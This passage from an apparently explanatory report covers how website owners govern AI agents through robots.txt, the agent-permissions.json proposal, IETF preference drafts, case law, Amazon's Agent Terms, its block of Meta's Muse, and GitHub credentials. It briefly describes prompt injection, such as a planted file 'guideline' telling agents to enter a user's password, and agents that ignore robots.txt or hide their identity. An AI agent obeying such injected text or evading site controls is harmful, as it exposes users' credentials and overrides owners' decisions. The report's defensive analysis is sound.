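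The standard doesn't settle the disagreement. It addresses crawlers, which it describes as automated clients, and gives a browser as an example of a client that displays pages. ChatGPT-User resembles a browser in that a person wants something from the page. But it might be that no one ever looks at the page, and the request comes from OpenAI's machine. A site owner who funds pages with advertising has lost a reader whether ChatGPT-User counts as a crawler or a browser.

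A provider can also change its stated policy on robots.txt. OpenAI's documentation once said that its robots.txt tags applied to ChatGPT-User as well as to its two crawlers. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI later removed this statement, and Search Engine World found the new wording still in place in November 2026. A site that had refused ChatGPT-User under the old wording no longer had OpenAI's assurance that the refusal would be honored, even though the site's own file had not changed.

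Companies that honour the file for their crawlers don't all read it in the same way. Amazon's programs may use a copy up to 30 days old, though the standard advises against using one older than 24 hours while the file is reachable. If they can't fetch the file, they treat it as nonexistent, even when the server is failing and the standard requires them to assume that everything is disallowed. If a file doesn't mention Amzn-SearchBot but allows other search bots, Amzn-SearchBot follows the rules for those, so the theatre could admit it by allowing a competitor's search bot.

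Amazon also uses robots.txt as a site owner. In November 2025 it added ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot to the programs it refuses, which already included GPTBot, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025). The analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas noticed the change in the public file. According to OpenAI, refusing OAI-SearchBot removes Amazon from ChatGPT's search answers, except as a navigational link, while the rule for ChatGPT-User may have no effect. Amazon is in a weak position to object to that, because it makes a similar exception for its own fetcher.

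### Who uses robots.txt, and who obeys it

The most thorough study is *Somesite I Used To Crawl* by Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), presented at the Internet Measurement Conference. It combined a survey of artists, measurements of popular websites and tests of crawlers.

Large sites reacted quickly to AI crawlers. In a study of 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024, 12–14% of the very largest refused at least one AI crawler completely by the end, compared with 8–10% of the others. But between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot. Many of them belonged to publishers that had used their robots.txt restrictions as leverage in selling OpenAI a licence.

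Artists were in a much weaker position. Of the 203 surveyed, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would probably use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. The researchers recruited through artists' own networks, and 83% of respondents had already taken some measure against AI, so the sample probably overstates how worried artists are in general and may also overstate how much they know about the subject.

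Many owners who know about robots.txt can't edit it. Liu and colleagues examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than three quarters were on eight hosting services. Only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a single button to disallow AI crawlers, and 49 of 293 artists had switched it on. The setting told customers that their site "won't be scanned to train AI models", but it only edited robots.txt. A small theatre that rents its website may have the same problem, and should find out what its host publishes on its behalf.

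To see which crawlers obey the file, the researchers set up two websites, one that refused all crawlers with an asterisk and one that refused AI crawlers by name. Over six months, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them respected the file, including GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching it, which the researchers couldn't explain.

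They also asked AI assistants to open the sites. In November 2024, the assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products checked robots.txt and did not fetch the pages. ChatGPT's store also offered apps that fetched pages through other companies' programs. Of the 23 such fetchers tested, only one properly fetched and respected the file, and 20 never requested it. The result for ChatGPT's own fetcher predates OpenAI's change of wording and is no longer a reliable guide to its behavior. The results for the small developers' fetchers are more worrying for site owners, who are unlikely to know those developers' names.

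Some owners block crawlers rather than just asking them to stay away. The researchers visited the 10,000 most popular sites first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and 14% of the sites refused the visits under the crawlers' names. The true share is probably higher, because the test couldn't detect blocking by IP address, and another 15% of sites refused the researchers' browser whatever name it used. Only 35 of the 1,433 sites that blocked the two crawlers also refused them in robots.txt, so a developer who reads only robots.txt would miss most of these refusals.

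Measurements from 2026 show how common the rules have become, but not whether crawlers obey them. Specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that 13% of 668,523 websites sampled in September had robots.txt rules for AI crawlers. Among the sites tracked by the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, 41.3% refuse Common Crawl's CCBot and 38.5% refuse Bytespider, according to its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Neither source's figures are directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who looked only at consistently popular sites.

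According to Search Engine Journal, TollBit, a company that tracks AI bots, counts every request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whether or not the bot's operator promised to comply. A visit from ChatGPT-User therefore counts the same as one from a crawler whose operator had agreed to stay away. That is reasonable from the perspective of the site owner, who refused both, but the count can't show how many companies break their promises.

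### A file for actions

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes agent-permissions.json, a file that covers what agents do on a page. A site places the file in a standard folder, at `/.well-known/agent-permissions.json`, and can override it for an individual page by linking to a different version from that page.

The file has four top-level fields, two of them mandatory:

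- `metadata` gives the version of the format, the date of the last update and the file's author.
- `resource_rules` covers particular elements of a page, such as a button or a form.
- `action_guidelines`, which is optional, describes wider behaviour in ordinary language.
- `api`, also optional, points agents to an interface made for programs, which the proposal prefers to clicking through pages.

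Each resource rule allows or forbids a kind of interaction, such as `read_content`, `click_element` or `submit_form`, with the element that a CSS selector identifies. The rule can also add modifiers, such as a rate limit or a requirement that a human confirm the interaction.

The theatre's rule on buying tickets could look like this, leaving out the metadata:

```
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "submit_form",
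    "selector": "#order",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": {
      "human_in_the_loop": true,
      "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 2,
                      "window_seconds": 3600 }
    } }
],
"action_guidelines": [
  { "directive": "MUST NOT",
    "description": "Buy more than four tickets for
      one customer, or buy tickets for resale." }
]
```

The first part lets an agent submit the order form at most twice an hour, and only after a person has confirmed. If Ana's agent had put four £60 seats in the basket, she would have had a chance to notice the £240 total. The limit of four tickets has to go in the second part, because a rate limit only restricts how often an agent submits the form, and a single submission could still order forty seats.

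An agent will follow the resource rules more reliably than the guidelines. A developer can build the resource rules into the software that operates the browser, which then checks each click or submission against the file and blocks forbidden ones before they reach the page. The guidelines go to the AI model as text, which it may misread or fail to follow. Some of the facts it needs also can't be determined from the theatre's page, such as whether Ana intends to resell her seats or bought four more yesterday through another agent.

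A dishonest site operator can also use text addressed to a model for prompt injection. For example, the operator could include a "guideline" that agents must enter the customer's password on another page. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted and to keep its rules separate from the user's instructions. Developers then have to build an agent that accepts restrictions from a stranger but not new tasks, and the two can be hard to tell apart when both are in plain English.

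Like robots.txt, the proposal has no means of enforcement. Its designers expect that many agents would follow a site's rules if they could read them, and that sites could then concentrate on blocking the rest. They think the proposal suits shops, booking services and public records better than sites that depend on advertising, which lose money even when an agent follows every rule. The theatre, for example, earns its money from tickets, so it has good reason to tell agents how to buy them.

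The team has built a Python library that lets agents read the file and a tool that generates one from a site's plain-language policies. But an owner gains little until widely used agents check for the file by default. Until then, the theatre would do better to cap the quantity in its own order form, which applies to every visitor. The file could still include the cap, so that an agent can read it before trying to buy twelve seats.

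### Preferences about AI training and search

The IETF began its own work on AI almost two years ago. Its AI Preferences group, AIPREF, is writing standards that let a site state how others may use its content. The group has adopted two drafts. In the first, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, Keller and Thomson (2026) define three categories:

- AI Training means using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model.
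- AI Use means giving content to such a model as input, when the user has not provided it directly.
- Search means using content in an application whose main purpose is to direct people to the original. Summaries don't count.

The second draft, *AI Preference Attachment* by Illyes and Thomson (2026), lets operators state these preferences in a line in robots.txt and in a header that the server sends with a page. The theatre could write `train-ai=n, search=y` to refuse training and allow search. Its preference on AI Use would then be "unknown", and the vocabulary draft doesn't specify what recipients should assume when a preference is unknown.

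Neither draft is a standard yet, and the September version of the vocabulary carries a warning that its contents don't reflect consensus. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group has come close to agreeing on training and has mostly agreed, provisionally, on search, but is still arguing about the uses in between.

Large companies have meanwhile moved ahead with a narrower scheme. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic's Kevin Kelley submitted a draft that lets a site refuse AI training with one group in robots.txt. The user-agent line names a purpose, `__usage_ai-training`, instead of a crawler, so owners don't have to keep adding new crawlers to a list. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support, but Cooper points out that the draft has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit one. Sites may still follow if the four companies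 adopt it.

The signal doesn't work yet. Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to in early 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date (Rijo, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, 2026). Google will also use it to keep pages out of the web sources that Gemini cites. Existing files don't express the new preference, even if they refuse every crawler, because an asterisk group never matches the new name (Sasson, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, 2026). OpenAI calls its support voluntary and says its existing controls will remain (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*), so the theatre should keep its GPTBot group.

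All of this concerns what happens to content after someone has obtained it, so the theatre could refuse training, AI use and search without saying whether agents may buy tickets. The AI Use category may still apply to agents, because when Ana's agent reads the programme, the page becomes input to a generative model. Keller and Thomson's draft leaves open whether a user who only gives a page's address has provided the page "directly". Depending on the answer, a theatre that refuses AI Use to keep its programme out of chatbots' answers might also be asking Ana's agent not to read it.

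### What courts have made of robots.txt

American courts have dealt with robots.txt mainly in copyright cases. In late 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented a technical protection by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. The law protects measures that effectively control access to a work, and the judge compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

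An older case, *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), reached a different conclusion on this point. The Internet Archive had chosen to honour robots.txt by hiding its archived copies of a site, so the file controlled access to those copies, and a court in Pennsylvania treated it as a technical protection. The defendants still won because they had not circumvented it. The two decisions suggest that the file's legal effect can depend on whether someone has built a system that acts on it.

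Courts have also considered whether owners give permission by leaving out a restriction. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer knew that a tag on his pages would stop Google from offering stored copies of them, and he chose not to use it. A Nevada court held that he had given Google an implied licence. But in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a New York court refused to find such a licence merely because websites hadn't used robots.txt to keep out a news-monitoring service. The court didn't want to make owners responsible for preventing copying.

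The file has more legal force in Europe, at least for training. EU copyright law lets companies mine published material unless the rightholder has reserved that right, and for online content the reservation should be machine-readable. Cooper notes that most of the largest AI developers have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to follow such signals. These rules don't cover an agent that fills in an order form.

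The closest American precedent for agents is still *Power Ventures*, where the refusal that counted was a letter to a particular company. A line in robots.txt that names the company's agent is also a written refusal, but the company could reply that nobody there had read it and that the standard disclaims any role in authorization. The theatre could help answer the first point with a server log showing that the agent fetched the file before visiting the disallowed pages.

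## Setting contract terms for agents

Robots.txt cannot express a rule such as a four-ticket limit, and nobody who reads the file promises to follow it. An owner can put such a limit into contract terms and sue a person who breaks it. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, so the owner has to show that the agent's user or provider agreed.

### How website terms come to bind

American courts generally enforce a website's terms only if the visitor had reasonable notice of them and did something that clearly showed agreement. Ticking a box next to a link to the terms normally meets both conditions. The page's design also matters. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that visitors who pressed a large green button had not agreed to the terms mentioned in small grey print nearby.

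Terms that a site merely links to are much weaker. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the same court held that a link to the terms at the bottom of the site's pages, near the checkout buttons, wasn't enough to bind a customer who had never read them.

Terms are more likely to bind a visitor who actually knows them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software queried Register.com's database of domain-name owners every day, and each answer came with conditions on its use. Verio argued that it saw the conditions only after it had the data. A federal appeals court in New York thought this argument might work for a first query, but not for a company that kept coming back. It compared Verio to a man who sees the price of apples only as he leaves a fruit stand, then returns every day to take more without paying.

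A website operator can make a user aware of its terms by letter. BoardFirst, a small company, charged Southwest Airlines passengers $5 to check them in online as early as possible, which got them a better place in the boarding queue. Its staff used each passenger's name and confirmation number. Southwest's site only linked to its terms, but the airline had written to BoardFirst about them. A Texas court held in 2007 that BoardFirst had accepted the terms by continuing to use the site once it knew about them.

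BoardFirst did much the same job as an agent provider, except that its own staff visited the site. Since the Ninth Circuit held that Comet's users are the ones who access Amazon, Perplexity could argue that it doesn't use the site and so can't accept terms by continuing to use it. A letter from the theatre would probably have more effect on a provider whose own servers log in.

### Who has agreed when an agent clicks "I agree"

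American law had rules for contracts made by software long before AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start an action or respond without a person reviewing it. Under the act, such a program can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what it did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

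That person will usually be the user. According to the drafters' commentary on the 1999 act, an electronic agent is a tool of whoever uses it, and people are generally responsible for what they do with their tools. So if Comet accepts the theatre's terms while buying Ana's seats, the contract is most likely between Ana and the theatre. Making the software doesn't by itself make Perplexity a party to the contract.

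The provider could become a party to the contract if the agent uses the provider's own account. With Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature, for example, Perplexity was the customer under Amazon's terms.

An agent may also click "accept" without anyone having agreed to the terms. If a malicious web page tricks Ana's agent into opening an account she never asked for, a court might not attribute that click to her, and the agent's provider never meant to accept anything for itself. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned of the law firm Fenwick, warns developers that a site may then try to remove the agent and hold the developer directly liable. It suggests building agents that pause and show the terms to the user or, at a minimum, record which terms they accepted and show them to the user afterwards.

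The law is less clear about an agent's ordinary mistakes. The 1999 act lets an individual cancel some transactions if she made an error while dealing with another party's program and the program gave her no chance to correct it. When Ana's agent buys four £60 seats instead of two cheaper ones, the error is the agent's, so this protection doesn't clearly apply. The drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously rather than just automatically, but left the courts to adapt the act's definition.

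European law starts from the authority the user gave the agent, so Ana might not be bound by the £240 order because she set an £80 limit, unless the theatre could rely on apparent authority. Rida adds that the online process must give the buyer information before the contract and a chance to review and correct the order. If the agent exceeded clear instructions, any claim for the resulting loss shifts towards the company that supplied the agent. An American court that treats the agent purely as a tool could instead hold Ana to the order.

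The theatre can avoid much of this uncertainty by having Ana herself accept its rules on agents when she opens her account. That doesn't help if an agent opened the account, or if the theatre added the rules later and only the agent saw them. Courts developed their tests of conspicuous notice for people looking at a screen, and they haven't settled whether a notice that only software has read counts as notice to the software's user.

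### Amazon's terms for customers

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) include "Agent Terms" that contain identification rules. In *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks the terms of 352 platforms, classes these rules as unique. The clauses were still in place on 11 August 2026.

Amazon's conditions define an agent as any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or organisation. The section on agents applies to anyone who uses, allows or enables an agent to interact with Amazon's services. "Enables" seems aimed at providers, but the section can't bind a provider that hasn't accepted the conditions. The definition has no exception for simple tools, so it might cover a browser extension that fills in an order form.

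Every request from an agent must include "Agent/[agent name]" in its user agent string. Comet, for example, would have to add a label such as `Agent/Comet` when the assistant is acting and remove it when Ana takes over. Ana can't do this herself unless Perplexity builds the feature into Comet.

Agents must not hide what they are, for example by imitating the speed or pattern of human typing and navigation. They also may not complete or bypass CAPTCHAs, so an agent that meets one should stop or hand control back to its user. The rule on speed is less clear, because a developer who slows an agent down to reduce the load on Amazon's servers might appear to be imitating a person, even if the agent is correctly labelled.

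An agent must also answer truthfully any question or prompt meant to find out whether it is human. This lets Amazon check for agents without relying on the user agent string. But developers train agents to be wary of instructions in web pages because of prompt injection, and an agent might ignore Amazon's question for the same reason. Developers would have to make an exception for such questions without also making the agent answer requests for, say, the user's password.

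Finally, an agent must stay away if Amazon asks it to, and must not evade measures that block or limit it. Amazon doesn't have to give a reason or warning. The clause refers to a request made to "the Agent", which can't receive a legal notice, so in practice Amazon has to tell the provider or the user.

The developer gets no guarantee in return for complying. Amazon may limit any agent "at our sole discretion", including one that has followed every rule. The conditions also exclude the use of robots for gathering data and "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices". An honestly labelled agent that compares two kettles could still break these conditions if they are read literally.

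### The seller agreement

Companies that sell through Amazon have a separate contract, the Business Solutions Agreement. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* announced an Agent Policy that requires agents to identify themselves as automated systems, comply with the policy at all times and stop access if Amazon asks. The title of EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* overstates the change, since Amazon's notice sets conditions for agents rather than banning them all.

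Sellers accepted the changes by continuing to use the service. According to PPC Land (2026), Amazon posted the notice on 17 February, giving sellers 15 days' notice. They immediately asked what counted as an agent. One seller asked whether "automated software" included a program that fetched new orders and sent back tracking numbers. Another asked about a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon. PPC Land points out that Amazon didn't specify in the notice how much automation makes a program an agent.

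These terms are probably more effective than the ones for shoppers. A seller that loses its Amazon account may lose most of its income, so it has a strong reason to ask its software suppliers whether they comply. A shopper who loses an account can shop elsewhere. Disputes with sellers also go to binding arbitration, without class actions, while under the Conditions of Use, shoppers' disputes go to courts in King County, Washington.

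eBay and Shopify have made a person's involvement in the purchase their main condition. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has required its prior permission for automated tools, including "buy-for-me" agents and any process that tries to place orders without human review. Shopify, which runs online shops for other merchants, added a notice to their robots.txt files in 2025. It refused agents that complete payment without a final human check, and directed developers to Shopify's own checkout tools. This condition would protect Ana from an unwanted £240 order better than Amazon's label does. The shop can't easily verify that a person looked, however, and a user may get into the habit of approving everything.

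### Amazon's block of Muse

Amazon soon applied its terms to Meta, a much larger company than Perplexity. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can send email, book travel and buy things. Meta (2026) said at the launch that each user's Muse runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud and asks before it makes a purchase.

Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store from Meta's AI assistant, Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday 20 September, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). People who sent Muse to the store saw a popup stating that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use" and that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions.

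As well as blocking the agent, the popup gives the customer actual notice of the terms while her agent is breaking them. This makes it harder for her to claim later that she had never heard of the rule, but only if she sees the popup herself, rather than just her agent.

Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would access the store, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Constantin reports that Amazon also complained that Muse scraped account data and bypassed the personalised parts of its pages, so that customers saw products chosen without regard to their shopping history. Muse's failure to identify itself is the clearest breach of the Agent Terms. The terms don't require a provider to announce its agent in advance.

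Meta had already said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people’s passwords or payment methods", because they go into secure storage that lets the agent use them without seeing them. This reduces the danger that a tricked agent will reveal a password. But the password is still on a machine in Meta's cloud, so Amazon's complaint about storage still applies. Meta also promised a version, due later in 2026, that encrypts the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. It didn't respond to reporters' questions about the block.

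By late November Meta and Amazon were negotiating. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the main issues were search results and advertising, and that any deal would probably need both chief executives' approval. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and an agent might skip the advertisements. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that the company could let outside agents in if they offered a "fair exchange of value".

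So the right to refuse agents also lets Amazon sell access, and it would apparently admit Meta's agent, which it now calls unauthorised, if Meta offered enough. Other large retailers have already made deals. Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026) lists Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify among Muse's partners. It also cites the fraud-prevention company Forter, which found that Muse placed 52% of agent orders on its merchant network between 19 and 25 November. Amazon is still working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

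### What an owner can do about a breach

Owners can most easily enforce their terms against their own customers. Amazon's conditions make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, and let Amazon cancel orders or close accounts at its discretion. Suing customers would achieve less, because contract damages compensate for a loss, and a shop can prove little loss when an agent buys a product at full price. But when a shop closes an account, it loses a willing buyer, which may be why Amazon changed its mind after suspending some Comet users.

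An owner can also claim that the provider interfered with the owner's contract with the customer. In California, the owner has to show that a valid contract existed, that the provider knew of it, that the provider intentionally acted to cause a breach or disruption, that a breach or disruption occurred, and that damage resulted. Sending the provider a letter that encloses the terms helps prove knowledge. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to keep records of such letters, their technical blocks and any evasion, because the Ninth Circuit's August ruling left contract and tort claims open.

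MDY sold Glider, a program that played *World of Warcraft* in customers' accounts while they were away. Blizzard, the game's owner, prohibited such bots in its terms, and a district court held MDY liable for interfering with Blizzard's contracts with players. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit applied Arizona law and set aside that part of the judgment because the parties still disputed facts about whether MDY had acted improperly, but it didn't rule out the claim. In a similar case about an AI agent, a provider that designs its agent to evade a block after receiving the terms would be in a weaker position than one that only offers a general-purpose browser.

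A claim for trespass to chattels doesn't require a contract. Trespass to chattels is an old civil wrong, interference with someone else's movable property, that American courts have extended to servers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge combined listings from several auction sites and sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. This was around 1.5% of eBay's traffic, but a California federal court ordered Bidder's Edge to stop. The court reasoned that others might do the same if Bidder's Edge were allowed to continue, and that together they could slow or crash eBay's system.

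The California Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. Intel told him to stop, and its staff spent time reading the emails and trying to block them. Intel objected to what the emails said, but the court held by four votes to three that sending them was not trespass, because they neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how the computers worked.

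One purchase by Ana's agent wouldn't meet that test, even if the theatre objected, but hundreds of agents reloading the seat map every second when popular tickets go on sale might meet it. The theatre would need records of slow pages or failed orders, and could have trouble holding any one provider responsible if the agents came from several.

### The limits set in the Bright Data cases

Meta's lawsuit against Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells data from websites, shows how far terms can reach on public pages. Meta sued over the scraping of Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024, Edward Chen, a federal judge in California, ruled against Meta because its terms, as written, didn't prohibit collecting public data while logged out. Bright Data had held accounts with Meta, but not everything it did on the public web counted as using them. Meta then dropped the case.

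X, formerly Twitter, had broader terms, but in May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed its complaint against Bright Data. The trespass claim failed because X hadn't plausibly alleged that Bright Data's requests impaired its servers. The contract claim over copying and selling posts conflicted with copyright law. X's users own their posts, and X has only a licence to use them. Alsup thought X was trying to create a private copyright system that would let it forbid copying that Congress had not prohibited.

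These rulings are more of a problem for an owner who wants to protect text than for one who wants to regulate purchases. If the theatre's terms forbid copying its programme, an American court may hold that copyright law overrides the clause. A limit of four tickets isn't about copying, and Ana has to log in to buy them. European owners may also have more freedom to restrict the use of their data. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the database directive didn't stop Ryanair from restricting the use of its flight data by contract, even if neither copyright nor the EU's special right in databases protected that data. PR Aviation had ticked a box to accept the terms.

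### Whether terms give owners too much power

Owners can use terms to forbid things that harm nobody. For example, Amazon could refuse an agent that helps a blind customer compare prices, and she couldn't negotiate an exception. In *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant*, Gruber (2026) points out that a human assistant could buy things on Amazon for an employer and that Amazon seemingly couldn't stop it. He asks how Muse is different, though he also thinks it's normal for a shop to cut off software it hasn't authorised.

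The BoardFirst case is a partial answer to him. Southwest did stop human helpers, because they worked for a company that served passengers on a large scale after the airline had told it not to. Muse, with more than 10 million users by October, is closer to BoardFirst than to one person's assistant. But the comparison doesn't show that Southwest's rule was good, and the passengers who paid $5 evidently wanted the service.

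Owners reply that they have few other means of control. Hacking law may not apply to an agent in the user's browser, robots.txt is voluntary, and trespass requires harm to the computer. Without enforceable terms, owners would rely more on technical blocks, which also shut out real customers. Like Amazon's security arguments, this is a stronger case for requiring agents to be identified than for letting owners refuse them all, especially when the owner is a shop that customers can't easily replace.

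### Three clauses for the theatre

The theatre has no reason to copy Amazon's terms in full, because it wants agents to buy tickets. It could add three clauses to the terms that customers accept when they open an account. The most important doesn't mention agents:

> You may buy up to four tickets per performance, whether you order them yourself or use software. We may cancel and refund any tickets above this limit, and any bought for resale.

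This clause applies to Ana even if the theatre never discovers that she used Comet, and the theatre can enforce it without going to court. It doesn't stop a tout who opens ten accounts under different names. The theatre may also discover a resale only after someone else has bought the ticket in good faith, and cancelling the ticket would then keep that person out.

> Software that buys tickets for you must identify itself in every request and must show you the seats and total price for approval before it pays.

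Ana can refuse to approve a £240 order, but she can't make Comet identify itself. If the theatre closed her account because of how Perplexity designed Comet, she might argue that the clause is unfair. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to her disadvantage. The theatre would do better to cancel the agent's session and let Ana finish the order herself.

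> If we tell you that we no longer accept a particular agent, you must stop using it on our site. We will name the agent and give our reason.

The theatre could display this notice as a popup, as Amazon did, and email it to Ana in case her agent closes the popup without telling her. The clause doesn't bind the provider, so the theatre should also send the provider a letter with the terms attached. The clause fails if the theatre can't tell which agent Ana is using, because the theatre then has no name to put in the notice.

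## Admitting agents by app installation and scoped credentials

An owner who issues credentials can prevent an agent from doing anything until the owner admits it, and can then limit it to what its credential covers. A contract clause, by contrast, helps only after an agent has visited and somebody has noticed. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, has one of the most complete credential systems of this kind. The theatre could keep its seat-map library there.

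### The life of a GitHub App

A GitHub App is a program that works on other people's repositories under its own name. Its developer registers it with GitHub, lists the permissions it needs and gets a private key that the app can use to prove its identity. Registration alone doesn't admit the app to anyone's repositories.

Permissions are separate for each kind of content. In GitHub's example, an app that tests code can request permission to read the code and write test results. Another app can manage a project's bug reports without access to the code.

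Suppose a company offers an agent that makes web graphics easier for blind people to use, and the theatre wants it to work on the seat map. When the theatre installs the app, GitHub shows the permissions the developer has requested, and the theatre chooses which repositories the app can access. It would include the seat-map library but not the private repository that holds its box-office software. However, the theatre can't refuse individual permissions. If the app requests permission to edit code when it only needs to comment on it, the theatre has to accept that or do without the app. If the developer later requests more permissions, GitHub notifies the theatre, which must approve them before the app gets them.

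The theatre may not realise how many people can consent on its behalf. By default, anyone with admin rights over a repository, including an outside contractor, can install an app there, unless the app requests permissions over the whole organisation or over the repository's administration. GitHub lets an organisation's owners restrict installation to themselves, and the theatre should probably do so.

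To act, the app signs a short statement with its private key and exchanges it for an installation token, which it then sends with each request. The token expires after an hour. The developer can request a token that covers fewer repositories or permissions than the theatre granted, but not more. Narrower tokens are useful for agents because agents read text written by strangers. If a bug report contains a prompt injection, an agent with a token for one repository can't be tricked into changing another.

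The app's actions appear under its own bot name, so the theatre can tell them from its employees' work. Owners can search the organisation's audit log by the person or agent that acted (GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*). The log also records a fingerprint of the token used, so an owner who learns that a token was stolen can list what the thief did with it (GitHub's *Identifying audit log events performed by an access token*). The log goes back 180 days, and only owners can read it (GitHub's *Accessing the audit log*).

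The theatre can withdraw its consent at any time by removing a repository from the installation, suspending the app or uninstalling it. GitHub then automatically notifies the developer that the installation has changed. Developers learn the owner's decision more reliably this way than through any of the instruments in the earlier sections.

A member of the theatre's staff may have separately authorized the app to act for her. That authorization remains in effect after a suspension, and GitHub advises users to revoke it too if they want to stop the app from acting for them anywhere on the site.

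### GitHub's agent apps

In June 2026 GitHub extended this system to AI agents made by its partners. A user can start an agent app by assigning it an issue, mentioning it in a comment on a pull request (a proposed change to the code) or prompting it on GitHub's agents page. At launch, GitHub said it would let anyone build agent apps in the following months. *Using agent apps*, GitHub's current instructions, describes the feature as still in public preview.

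Running an agent app takes several decisions by different people, which GitHub's *Agent apps* sets out:

- Someone with the right to do so installs the app on the account that owns the repository.
- GitHub points out during installation that the app includes an agent and asks whether to enable it.
- If the organisation belongs to a larger enterprise, an administrator there must also have switched on a policy that permits agent apps.
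- The first time a user starts the agent, she authorizes it to act on her behalf.

The second step is the most unusual. An owner might admit a program that follows fixed rules but not one that decides for itself what to change, and an ordinary list of permissions wouldn't show which kind it was.

Many of the partners' agents also act on systems outside GitHub. In a walkthrough by GitHub, a developer asks an agent from LaunchDarkly, a company whose software switches features on and off for chosen users, to prepare the gradual release of a change. The agent creates the switch in LaunchDarkly and adds the code for it to the pull request. If the customer's LaunchDarkly account requires approval, the agent requests it instead of applying the change, so installing the app on GitHub doesn't override LaunchDarkly's approval rules.

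### Credentials that a user issues alone

An agent can also reach a repository without anyone installing anything. Its user can give it a personal access token, which works like a password for programs, or authorize it through OAuth, the standard behind "Allow this app to access your account?" prompts. When the user approves, the app gets a token instead of her password. In both cases the agent acts as the user, and its work appears under her name.

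GitHub has two kinds of personal access tokens. The older "classic" kind can access every repository that the user who created it can access. The newer fine-grained kind can access only chosen repositories belonging to a single user or organisation. By default, an organisation's owner has to approve a fine-grained token before it can access anything private, but classic tokens don't need approval, according to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*. An owner who wants to restrict classic tokens has to block all of them.

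Whether an ordinary OAuth app needs an owner's approval depends on the organisation's settings. GitHub restricts these apps by default in new organisations, so an owner has to approve each one before it can use the organisation's private resources. Without that restriction, any app that a member authorises can also access the organisation's resources, according to GitHub's *About OAuth app access restrictions*.

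| Credential | Who creates it | Has the organisation consented? |
|---|---|---|
| Installation token | The app, after someone has installed it | Yes, to this app, with these permissions and repositories |
| OAuth token | A user who authorizes the app | Yes, if restrictions are on and an owner approved the app; otherwise only the user has |
| Fine-grained personal token | A user | By default yes, to this token |
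| Classic personal token | A user | No, unless leaving classic tokens enabled counts as consent |

Even an owner who approves a fine-grained token may not know that she is admitting an agent. She sees an employee's name and a list of permissions, but the employee can give the token to any software. An app installation is more informative because the owner approves the program itself.

According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a user can't yet use a fine-grained token, the safer kind, to contribute to a public repository of which she isn't a member, and must use a classic token instead. A developer who wants her agent to propose a fix to the theatre's library through GitHub's API may therefore have to give it her broadest kind of token, although the theatre never admitted her account or her agent.

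### Administrator consent in workplace software

Companies face the same problem with employees' agents. An employee who connects an AI assistant to her work email exposes messages that belong to her employer and were often written by other people. She is the agent's principal, and her employer is the system owner.

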